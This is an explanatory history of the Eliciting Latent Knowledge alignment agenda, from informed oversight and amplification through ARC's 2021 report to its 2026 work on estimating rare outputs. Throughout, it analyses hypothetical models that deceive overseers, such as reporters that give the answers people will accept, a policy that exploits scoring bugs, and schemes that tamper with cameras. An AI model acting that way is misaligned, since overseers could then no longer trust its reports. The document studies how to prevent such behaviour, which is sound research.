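# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: the origins and course of a research agenda, 2021 to 2026

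## What eliciting latent knowledge asks for, and the main dates

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that act as people intend. A model that learns to predict the world may pick up facts that its overseers cannot observe. ELK is the problem of training such a model to answer questions honestly from what it has learned, including questions whose answers nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem under that name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published in December 2021 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They acknowledged that other researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous ten years, and claimed as their contribution a more precise discussion of the problem and of why it appears difficult.

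### The diamond and the camera

The report's main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from theft. The building is full of sensors and actuators, which are devices that move or switch things in the room. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work out how to operate the actuators against a skilled thief, so the owner trains an AI system to do it.

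The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People watch the forecast videos and judge whether each outcome looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast video scores best.

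The score depends only on the camera's picture. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others lose it but leave the picture unchanged because somebody has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. When the actions are too complicated for a person to follow, the judge cannot tell these outcomes apart, and the plan that protects the diamond scores no higher.

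The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, and it could hardly do so unless its internal computation somehow took account of the tampering. In that sense the predictor, unlike the judge, "knows" that the diamond is gone. The authors offer this as an intuition, not a proof. If it is right, the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has a true answer that exists only inside the predictor. The knowledge is latent because it shapes the forecast without appearing in it.

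Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they don't rely on it. A sufficiently capable planner may defeat any given set of sensors, and the owner would be in a permanent contest with a system that searches for ways to fool people. An honest answer to the question would be more useful than another camera, because a "no" is enough to reject a plan even if nobody understands how the tampering works.

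"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" defines the problem narrowly. A failure counts only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer about something concrete, and has the information that shows the answer is wrong. A model probably meets the last condition when it correctly forecasts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event took place. Borderline cases fall outside the problem, as do questions about what the system is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". The paper uses the example of whether a diamond is in a room because that is a plain matter of fact.

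### Two reporters with the same score

The proposal adds a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases they can judge with confidence. For instance, a weak AI might operate the vault, so that any theft or tampering is crude enough to be obvious on the video. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy questions will also answer the hard ones honestly.

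Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out and converts it into human terms. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, while a person thinks in categories such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which category contains that point. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

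| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | What a person would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers depart from the labels people have written. On cases like the first two rows, both reporters match every label, so their loss is identical and the labels don't steer training toward the honest one. The reporters differ only on cases like the third row, which people cannot label correctly because they see a diamond and would write "yes". Adding such cases to the training data with people's own labels would do harm, because it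 would penalize the direct translator for answering truthfully. Asking people to approve or reject finished answers has the same problem, since they see the same video.

Human labelling errors give the human simulator a further advantage in training. Suppose people label 10,000 easy videos and get 20 wrong. A perfect human simulator reproduces all 10,000 labels, including the mistakes, while a perfect direct translator answers those 20 correctly and training penalises it for doing so. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume flawless labels, because the problem remains even when both reporters fit the labels equally well.

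If training produces the human simulator, asking questions doesn't help the owner. The reporter answers as a deceived person would, so the search procedure again scores plans higher for deceiving people successfully. ARC announced the report in *ARC's first technical report* (2021) and described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The direct translator performs that mapping, which the human simulator doesn't need.

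*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that nobody could say whether training would produce the human simulator or a reporter that translates. Translation seemed plausible at first sight, since the predictor already models the scene. The report then considers richer training data and penalties on the reporter's internal workings, and gives a counterexample to each proposal it examines in detail.

### What would count as a solution

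ELK belongs to a larger aim that Christiano calls intent alignment. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Such a system can still make mistakes, but a system that pursues something else is not intent aligned, however competent it is. ARC connects ELK to this aim in its recruitment notice, *Researcher (expression of interest)*, where it describes its work, roughly, as a search for training objectives that give systems an incentive to report their internal beliefs honestly.

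The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a solution that holds in the worst case. It explains on its website that it is dissatisfied with an algorithm as soon as it can see a plausible story of how the algorithm eventually breaks down. Under this rule, the SmartVault story is enough to reject training on easy questions, because a real network could turn into a human simulator and no argument rules that out. Nobody has to show that one would.

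Christiano and colleagues gave two main reasons for such a strict test. They feared that a method that works on systems of human ability might fail soon afterwards, when systems outsmart their overseers, with little warning and no time to invent a replacement. They also thought that the strict version might be easier to work on, because researchers can test an idea on a simplified example in an afternoon of discussion without waiting for an experiment. The solution must also need only slightly more computation than training the same model without safeguards, since otherwise someone would have a strong incentive to build a more dangerous system that needs less computation.

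The test can rule out useful methods. ARC concedes on its website that it may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A method that fails in theory may work on every model that exists today, and a developer who needs a safeguard this year has good reason to use it. ARC uses its standard because it wants to know in advance that a method will keep working as models grow more capable.

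### From informed oversight to competing with sampling

The problem was described before it was called eliciting latent knowledge. Taylor and colleagues (2016), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, listed "informed oversight" among eight open research areas. They asked how to train systems whose actions an overseer can accurately assess, and credited Christiano with a strong influence on the problem. In one of their examples, a system that writes novels might plagiarise and lightly rewrite an existing book. A human judge who is cleverer than the system in most respects could still fail to notice, because such plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. Their reference list dates Christiano's essay on the subject to April 1, 2016.

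Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. He then founded ARC. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, a machine-written summary of the Wikipedia article, dates the founding to April 2021. A researcher who spent two weeks at ARC recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work.

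In the ELK report, ARC hoped that within a year it would either be well on the way to a solution or understand clearly what made the problem so difficult. It later changed its method and began to look for formal explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. These explanations would be written for an algorithm to use and might be too long for any person to read. Such an explanation might show when a network gives its usual output for an unusual reason, as when the picture of a diamond comes from a doctored camera. ARC still refers readers to the ELK report for its broader agenda, and calls formal explanations the most promising approach to that agenda.

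In 2025 ARC chose a more concrete target, to estimate from a network's structure how often it misbehaves (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and count, but such sampling will almost certainly miss a disastrous output that occurs once in a billion billion inputs. Work on rare outputs had begun a year earlier with experiments on language models, according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports an algorithm that beats sampling for a simple type of network, on average over random settings of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Trained networks are far from random, so the result is a first step towards the systems that ELK is about.

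| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | Paul Christiano publishes an essay on the informed oversight problem. |
| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues include informed oversight among eight open research areas. |
| 2017 | Christiano begins to lead alignment research at OpenAI. |
| April 2021 | Christiano founds the Alignment Research Center. |
| December 2021 | ARC publishes the report on eliciting latent knowledge. |
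| 2022 | ARC holds a prize contest for proposed solutions. |
| 2022 | ARC turns to formal explanations of how networks behave. |
| 2023 | ARC's evaluations team separates from it and becomes METR, which tests what AI systems can do. |
| 2024 | Christiano leaves for the US government's AI Safety Institute. |
| 2024 | ARC runs experiments on estimating rare outputs of language models. |
| 2025 | ARC adopts the goal of outperforming random sampling and states its matching sampling principle. |
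| 2026 | ARC reports an estimator that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights. |
| 2026 | ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd open a public competition to improve such estimators. |
| 2026 | Christiano returns to ARC as executive director. |

### What the evidence can show

A written argument can rule out a method. The SmartVault story rules out training on easy questions, provided that one accepts the worst-case standard and finds the scenario possible. Such arguments cannot easily establish that a method works, because there may be a counterexample that nobody has thought of yet. An experiment shows what happened in the models that researchers tested, usually on questions whose answers they already knew, since they needed those answers to score the results. A method that succeeds in these tests may still fail with a model that knows more than its testers. Statements by ARC's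 own researchers show what insiders believe, and they are most informative when they run against the organisation's interest. *A Mike's-Eye View*, for example, says that its writer could not begin to explain how detecting unusual internal reasons would work. Favourable statements need more caution. The 2025 post in which an ARC researcher described the fastest progress he had seen there since 2022 also invited readers to apply for jobs.

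## Early arguments: informed oversight and amplification, 2016 to 2021

Informed oversight started as an obstacle to a training plan in which an overseer scores each action an AI system takes and the system learns to choose actions that score well. The plan needs accurate scores. In the 2016 plagiarism example, a system rewrites an existing novel and knows which one it used. The judge doesn't know, so a well-disguised copy gets the same score as a good original novel.

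A judge can be more capable than the agent it oversees and still reward it wrongly. *Informed oversight*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states the problem formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an action y, and B gives it a reward B(y), but B cares about the value U(y). If B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict the direction of B's error, then A earns the most reward by doing what B wants. In the case of the rewritten novel, the estimate is not efficient, because A knows that it is too high. B may not know this, even if it is the better writer and critic.

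The copy of *informed oversight* on the forum LessWrong includes attempted remedies. One is to let B watch A's thought processes, so that B has all the information A has. This requires B to understand something about how A's mind is built, and the entry includes a request for a solution with weaker assumptions. Another, for a case where the action ought to be random, is to reward A for choosing it in a provably random way, but this does not appear to carry over to very different problems.

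In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed deterring plagiarism by combining a small chance of detection with a large penalty. Suppose the overseer has a list of a million hints, one of which would expose a copied book. If the overseer tries one hint at random, the chance of catching the plagiarism is one in a million, so the penalty must be more than a million times the gain from plagiarizing. The scheme works only if such a list exists and the agent correctly understands the odds. Saunders left open how to draw up the list in general and how to estimate the chance of detection.

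Christiano later revised his account, using computer security as his example instead of plagiarism. An overseer who watches a sequence of bits cross an interface learns almost nothing about what those bits will do. To deter the agent from causing trouble, the overseer has to detect any trouble it causes deliberately, and even a mundane gap in the overseer's understanding could hide an attack. He therefore asked for an overseer that knows every particular thing the agent knows. A reader asked whether it would suffice to understand a model well enough to rule out malign behaviour. Christiano replied that the overseer must understand what facts the model "knows", which is less than understanding the model fully and has nothing to do with malice. ELK has almost the same requirement, but the exchange did not provide a method for meeting it.

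### Building a stronger overseer from copies

Amplification was Christiano's proposal for making the overseer stronger. It works in rounds:

1. People train a first model to imitate a person who answers questions in, say, ten minutes.
2. A person takes a harder question, splits it into five smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the model and combines the answers.
3. People train a second model to imitate the whole team, so that one model now does the work of a person with five assistants.
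4. The person works with copies of the second model, and the cycle repeats.

If every imitation were perfect, the first team would do six ten-minute pieces of work, the second 31, and the fifth 3,906, which is about 650 hours. No person would handle more than one piece. The hope is that the final system stays safe because people can directly evaluate the smallest pieces. Christiano and colleagues say that debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, also relies on breaking a task down.

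The recursion supplies more labour, but it does not guarantee that the overseer knows what the model knows. If the team scores a new model's answers, that model may have learned something in training that none of the copies did, so the team may be unable to judge the answers properly, as with the rewritten novel. Christiano described informed oversight as the step that tries to make the overseer capable enough to know what the model knows. Training the model purely to imitate the team weakens its incentive to deceive, because it isn't rewarded for pleasing the team, but also gives it little incentive to surpass the team.

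Another difficulty is that a cleverly written input might mislead the person inside the team. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes one response, a low-bandwidth overseer who may process only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes everything else to copies unread. Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word sequences, while 10³⁰ corresponds to sequences of seven or eight words. With the smaller set, people would therefore have to solve hard problems while seeing about two words at a time. It is an open question whether anybody can split up a task such as a medical diagnosis under that limit.

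Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the recursion in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They used algorithmic puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. For example, the program can work out the result of repeating a shuffle sixteen times by asking two questions about repeating it eight times. The network learned from these decompositions without being given correct answers to the hard questions, and it learned to solve the puzzles only modestly more slowly than a network trained on correct answers. The result supports the claim that a learner can use answers to easy questions to learn to answer hard ones. It provides little evidence about informed oversight, because the researchers knew in advance how to split the puzzles and could check every answer.

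Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted the plan as a whole. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* he complained that Christiano's replies to separate objections did not fit together, and that he could see no single "concrete setup" in which the whole scheme worked. He did not regard the difficulties as minor or technical. The 2018 puzzles do not address his objection, which was to using the scheme for powerful systems in the real world.

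### Information that nobody can check

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) gives a sharper account of what amplification might miss. He begins with a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. People can check its predictions against what she says. To predict well, the model may represent what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check statements about her thoughts.

He calls information accessible if people can check it directly, or if the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people can check also gives correct answers about that information. For instance, a model that learns to forecast tomorrow might also forecast next month. All other information is inaccessible. People want to know how much money they have, for example, but can only read a bank statement, and they can see what is on a screen but not whether somebody has compromised the computer.

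A reader objected to the definition because the simplest model might give false answers to the uncheckable questions. Christiano replied that he meant correct transfer, so the weight of Neptune is accessible only if the model's answers are evidence about that weight. The reader accepted this but pointed out that people still could not tell correct transfer from incorrect, which is the practical problem.

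The central argument compares two ways of extending M, a model that answers only accessible questions. The first, M\*, uses M's machinery to explain what is going on in Alice's head. The second, which Christiano names BAD, replaces each question with "Which answer will make the trainer happiest?" That question is accessible because people can check the trainer's reaction. BAD may well be simpler than M\*, because it needs only this substitution, while M\* needs new machinery to put inaccessible facts into words. Once M understands enough about its own training, BAD should also score at least as well as M\*, and it may score better if people make mistakes.

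Christiano saw one possible advantage for honesty, which is that BAD does more computation than a model that simply reports the truth, because it must also decide what to say. But if developers just preferred the model that computes least, they would lose performance that competitors keep. He also considered consistency checks and using earlier versions of a model to check later ones, but found no obvious way forward.

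To show why it matters if some facts stay out of reach, he imagines a company that runs entirely on tests of easily measured quantities. It would use up every resource it could not measure, such as code quality and customer goodwill, and competitors would overtake it. People who can steer AI systems only by checkable measures would be in a similar position against systems that plan with everything they know. Any accessible long-term goal would be enough for the dangerous systems, but people need access to the particular goal of human flourishing.

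Christiano did not think it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve alignment on its own as systems grow, because amplification would eventually encounter knowledge it never produces. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic about amplification, he said the post did not reflect any such change. He was trying to identify the hard cases for amplification, which he suspected would be hard for other strategies too. He considered amplification the best concrete strategy available and doubted any other approach did better on this problem.

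In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint restates the difficulty by imagining a society that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. It trains a network on a few hundred days of observations and gets accurate forecasts of where the planets will appear, without learning why they move. Flint concludes that people need to understand how such systems work and should not rely on searching for one whose outputs look right. Another reviewer was more pessimistic, expecting a permanent trade-off between safety and performance whatever method people used to reach the hidden information.

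### Learning what to believe from the data

About a month later, Christiano proposed a way around the problem in the post *Learning the prior*. A prior is what a reasoner finds plausible before looking at the data. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the post argues that a neural network also has something like a prior, and that it is significantly worse than a person's. The later study *notes on learning the prior* explains that Christiano treated this as a safety problem as well as a waste of data because a network with the wrong prior can learn the wrong thing from good examples.

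If every husky in a set of training photographs stands on snow, a network might learn either that huskies look like wolves or that huskies are the dogs on snow, because both rules fit the photographs equally well. A person would find the rule about snow implausible. Christiano wanted human judgments of plausibility to decide between such rules, without anyone having to study billions of photographs.

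His method looks for a body of background text, Z, that a person could take as given. Each candidate gets the score

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how plausible the person finds Z at first. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person would assign to the correct label y for an example x if they assumed Z were true. The sum runs over the whole data set. A computer searches for the Z with the highest score, and the person judges one example or one text at a time.

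Using the best Z, the person labels a random sample of the new cases, and a network learns to imitate those labels. Generalising from the old data to the new cases then depends on human judgement, so the network only has to generalise between cases of the same kind, which networks do fairly well. Beth Barnes explained and developed the idea in early 2021 under the name imitative generalisation, which ARC uses in the ELK report.

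Christiano was more optimistic after writing this than he had been a month before. He thought the approach might solve the problem of inaccessible information, and said he could no longer name a possible obstacle that amplification and debate could not overcome. He also saw serious drawbacks. Finding Z might be much harder than training an ordinary network, and for powerful systems Z might be as long as a library. No person could read it then, so amplification or debate would have to judge it piece by piece.

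Readers found further gaps in Christiano's method. Suppose developers train a model on N human answers and then ask it 10N more questions from the same pool, and the model gives a catastrophic answer at random once in 10N questions. It has about a 90 per cent chance of giving no catastrophic answer in training, and about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method controls only the average quality of the answers, and that developers would need something else for failures too rare to appear in training. ARC's later work on rare outputs addresses the same problem.

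Another reader asked whether Z could be small, since if it had to hold everything a competitive network had learned, it might end up looking like the network's own weights. Christiano replied that this was his main reservation too. He had originally imagined Z as a huge text that another network would represent in compressed form, but had generally moved away from that picture. By then he expected that Z would have to reflect the structure of the network itself, so people would again face something they could not read.

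### Errors that the honest side cannot find

Debate was supposed to help people judge material too large for one person to judge alone. Two AI systems argue opposite sides and point out weaknesses in each other's case, so the judge needs to settle only the small point on which they finally disagree. This helps if an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a case where the honest debater cannot find the flaw, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

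A dishonest debater can present an argument with a hundred steps, each of which looks about 99 per cent likely to be right. The conclusion is false, so at least one step is wrong, but the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false from other evidence without knowing which step fails. If it challenges a step at random, it will probably pick a sound one and lose the point. Cross-examining the dishonest debater does not help, because it doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. If the judge rejected every long argument whose steps are individually plausible but might hide an error, honest arguments of a hundred steps would also fail, because an opponent could always claim that there was a flaw somewhere.

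The problem of obfuscated arguments weakened the hope that enough assistance would always let an overseer see what was wrong. It does not show that debate fails on every subject, since many disputes come down to a point that somebody can check. ARC gave a different reason for turning to ELK. Christiano and colleagues list obfuscated arguments among the earlier work on obstacles to debate and amplification, then assume for the sake of argument that such methods succeed. Christiano judged at the end of 2021 that the most severe difficulties appear even if these methods work.

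### The two rivals before they had their names

In the spring and summer of 2021 Christiano wrote a series of posts in which he asked whether a model trained to answer questions would answer honestly, by putting its own beliefs into words, or would use its knowledge of people to predict what they would answer. He presented this as a special case of the question in *Inaccessible Information*.

The pair therefore predates the ELK report by at least eighteen months.

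| Date | Text | Answers from what the model knows | Answers that people will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | *Inaccessible Information* | M\*, or the intended policy | BAD, or the instrumental policy |
| Spring and summer 2021 | The posts on honest answers | Answering honestly | Predicting human answers |
| December 2021 | The ELK report | Direct translator | Human simulator |

The three versions of the rival differ slightly. BAD gives whatever answer will get the lowest training loss, even if that means exploiting a bug it has detected in the scoring software. The human simulator only predicts what a person would believe. The two behave alike when the loss measures agreement with people's answers.

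*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, published in May 2021, proposes a remedy. A model of the world that includes people already has most of what it needs to predict their answers, so answering honestly seems to require many extra parameters. Christiano suggested requiring the honest answers and the predicted human answers to agree on the training questions. This requirement rules out many mistaken models of people, so developers need fewer additional parameters to describe people. If describing honesty takes a million parameters and the requirement saves a million elsewhere, the total does not increase.

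Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at MIRI, analysed the proposal in July in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers: lots of problems and some solutions*. He looked for ways a dishonest model could easily meet the same requirement, and suggested repairs for some of them. The idea reappears in modified form in the ELK report, where a footnote expresses the hope that a reporter's parameters might do "double duty" by also helping to define the predictor. The body of the report gives a counterexample to the resulting method.

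### An older line of work on ontologies

Researchers around MIRI had approached the problem from a different direction, asking what happens to an agent's goal when its model of the world changes. An agent might aim to maximise the number of diamonds, using a model in which "diamond" is a basic kind of object. If it then adopts a model made of atoms, nothing in the new model has that label. Ontology identification is the task of matching one model's ontology, the set of things it treats as existing, to another's so that the goal keeps its meaning.

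Peter de Blanc's *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems* is the earliest account of the problem that Christiano and his colleagues at ARC knew of. De Blanc's solution uses bisimulation, which pairs states of the old model with states of the new one when they behave the same way. Christiano and colleagues think this solution is vulnerable to a counterexample like those they raise against their own proposals. They add that this would probably not surprise de Blanc, who did not claim that his method works in the worst case.

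Christiano and colleagues came closer to Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, which they say discusses essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator. In the title, the finger is human judgement and what it points at is the event itself. Yudkowsky worried most about errors in the labels, while ARC concentrated on a model's tendency to learn the human simulator even from perfect labels, because a model of a person may be simpler than a translation of what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues see this as a difference over where to start on the same problem.

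In its December 2021 announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described ELK's core difficulty as closely related to ontology identification. ARC wrote in the report that readers who find ELK important should give significant credit to the MIRI researchers who were interested in the problem long before. ARC claims to work in a more concrete setting, in which gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network) produces a predictive model. ELK also has a narrower goal. Earlier researchers often wanted a translation good enough to evaluate strange futures and borderline cases, which ELK leaves out.

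The path traced here from informed oversight to ELK is partly a reconstruction. After the ELK report came out, one reader described *Inaccessible Information* as apparently a step towards it, and the argument they share supports that reading. The ELK report lists *informed oversight* among Christiano's earlier thinking, but its short account of how he came to the problem starts with his worry that training might produce a competent agent with goals of its own. He turned to imitative generalisation, hoping people could learn what such an agent knows without building it, but then saw that this might not help. If the agent cared about something simple in its own model of the world, people could have that model and still be unable to tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous.

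## The 2021 report and its method of counterexamples

Much of the ELK report consists of proposals followed by counterexamples to them. Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who looks for ways those proposals could fail. One person can play both parts. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes his own work as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails.

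### The builder and the breaker

A round of the game goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a possible world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may reply that the breaker's world is implausible, and can ask for more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

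Whoever loses the argument must try again, the breaker with another test case or the builder with a new strategy. The authors hoped to finish with a strategy that nobody could defeat on paper, which they could then start to test in practice. A test case that defeated every strategy would also be useful, because it would cast doubt on whether ELK is possible at all.

Both players start with rough ideas. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole class of strategies, and the builder adds details only if the breaker has trouble. Either player must be able to make a vague claim precise when asked, much as a mathematician writing an informal proof expects that somebody could formalise it.

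The breaker's stories sometimes turn out to be impossible. Christiano's first counterexample to imitative generalisation was an AI that predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom. Such a simulation is impossible if the computer running it is part of the world, because the computer would have to simulate itself. He dropped that version but found the same difficulty with a predictor whose concepts are merely unfamiliar to people.

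In the report's standard test case, the predictor and the human each reason with their own Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Inference in a Bayes net means working out the likely values of hidden variables from observed ones. The human's net has variables such as "where the diamond is". The direct translator calculates the values of the human's variables from the predictor's variables, while the human simulator does inference in the human's net. No one expects a real neural network to be this tidy, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the case is logically consistent and physically possible, so a strategy that is supposed to work in the worst case must handle it.

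### Giving the labeller more knowledge

People can label only what they understand, so the builder's first repairs give the labeller more knowledge. A trusted person could operate the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the wrong answer, while the direct translator gets the right one.

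The breaker then proposes a better simulator, which does the best inference it can with human concepts and so checks all one hundred weaknesses. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. The new labels therefore don't favor the direct translator over the simulator. After training, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the simulator would still say that the diamond is safe.

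The next repair is to use AI assistants to speed up science until the operator understands transistors as well as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues assume here that debate or amplification would make the assistants honest. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may pick up some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process that produces understanding in people. They think, for example, that a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Since a solution is allowed only slightly more computation than ordinary training, people could reach that limit before they learn what the predictor knows.

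Imitative generalisation avoids that problem by searching directly for the change to the human model that gives the best predictions. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could forecast the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond is there.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge compares this to aliens giving us the code that runs our universe. People who studied the code might recognise familiar objects in it, perhaps within a few years, and the match might then seem obvious. But the report could not explain how people would recognise the correct match in whatever model they received, so the original problem remained. Better labels let people judge more cases, but the bad reporter then imitates the best-informed person the training budget could produce instead of an ordinary observer.

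### A penalty worked through

If both reporters match every label, something other than the labels must separate them. The builder can add a term to the loss that depends on how the reporter works:

total = answer loss + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If two reporters have equal answer losses, the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss for any such λ.

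It is natural to penalise the length of the reporter's description, since the human simulator must contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But this penalty can favour either reporter. In an invented example, the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the translator has to define 500 concepts. The penalty then favours the translator if its definitions average less than 2,000 bits each, and the simulator if they average more.

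| Invented case | Bits to define one concept | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small predictor | 400 | 200,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Direct translator |
| Large predictor | 6,000 | 3,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Human simulator |

With λ at one millionth per bit, the totals for the small predictor are 0.2 for the translator and 1 for the simulator, so training favors the honest translator. For the large predictor they are 3 and 1, so training favors the simulator. Doubling λ doubles all four totals and changes neither result. The two reporters have equal totals when a concept takes 2,000 bits.

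The builder can try training a separate reporter for each question. A reporter that deals only with diamonds needs one definition, so in the second case it takes 6,000 bits, while a simulator still needs its whole model of human reasoning. The breaker then makes the predictor larger again, until one definition takes more than 1,000,000 bits. To illustrate how this might happen, Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room when the predictor represents the room as molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each step makes the translation longer. They admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that the translation could not grow for ever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they see no obvious limit for other kinds of mismatch.

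The report also gives a more precise version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor knows the cells and the rules. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or collide. The translator must store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator stores only how objects behave, and the report assumes that its length grows more slowly. The simulator is therefore the shorter reporter when the objects are large enough.

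### Penalties for time and for where the reporter looks

A penalty on computing time can also end up favoring the simulator over the translator. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the predictor has 10¹³ variables and the translator must read one in a thousand. The translator then takes 10¹⁰ steps, so a simulator that needs 10⁹ steps is faster.

This penalty was harder to defeat than the one on length, though. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to reason from the video afresh. That saving might grow as predictors grow. It helps only if the training questions require hard inference that the translator can avoid. An encrypted message, for example, would be very hard to decode, but it might be equally hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that would give the translator a lasting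 advantage.

The builder can also penalize the reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it relies on. If a thief replaces the camera's view with a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed the whole video, because its answer depends on whether people will see the rip.

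In the breaker's counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera first, and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. When he tampers with the camera, it is not yet settled whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter can save time by stopping once it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, training may produce a reporter that calls the diamond safe when it is about to be stolen.

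Another penalty relies on the translator working with only one particular predictor. If somebody rearranges the predictor's internal variables, the translator's answers become gibberish, but the simulator's do not, because it needs only the video. The builder therefore penalises reporters that work with many predictors. The breaker responds with a simulator that checks whether it is attached to the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers if it isn't. The check requires few extra parameters when the predictor is simple to describe, even if it is enormous. A model of low-level physics, for example, can be enormous but simple to describe, because a vast number of atoms obey the same short laws.

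### Asking for consistency, or for usefulness

The penalties described so far apply to a reporter's answers in one situation at a time. Comparing its answers across many situations might catch a story that is convincing in each case but wrong overall. In the report's example, a thief takes the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across all the plans considered, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened.

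Some plans have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that X helps to corrupt the camera, and assigns a 49 per cent chance of tampering when X is present. People notice X but miss its significance, so they still put the chance at 1 per cent.

| Answers when X is present | Tampering | Diamond successfully defended | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
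|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The predicted video shows a diamond half the time. A person who sees the diamond thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, and that either is enough on its own. The simulator's answers therefore make the two events exclude each other far more often than would happen by chance. A penalty on this pattern would favour the translator.

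The breaker's reporter starts as a human simulator, looks for such patterns and changes its answers to hide them. To do this, it has to know in which direction people are mistaken about X, and finding out might require many runs of the predictor, each using a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the human net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, an intermediate model of size 2N could reveal the human errors with negligible computation. They call this argument far from watertight, and think some consistency check may still make honesty take much less computation than cheating.

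The report conjectures, however, that a cheating strategy always exists. If none existed, consistency alone could determine the truth, whereas people usually also need a preference for simple explanations that have worked before.

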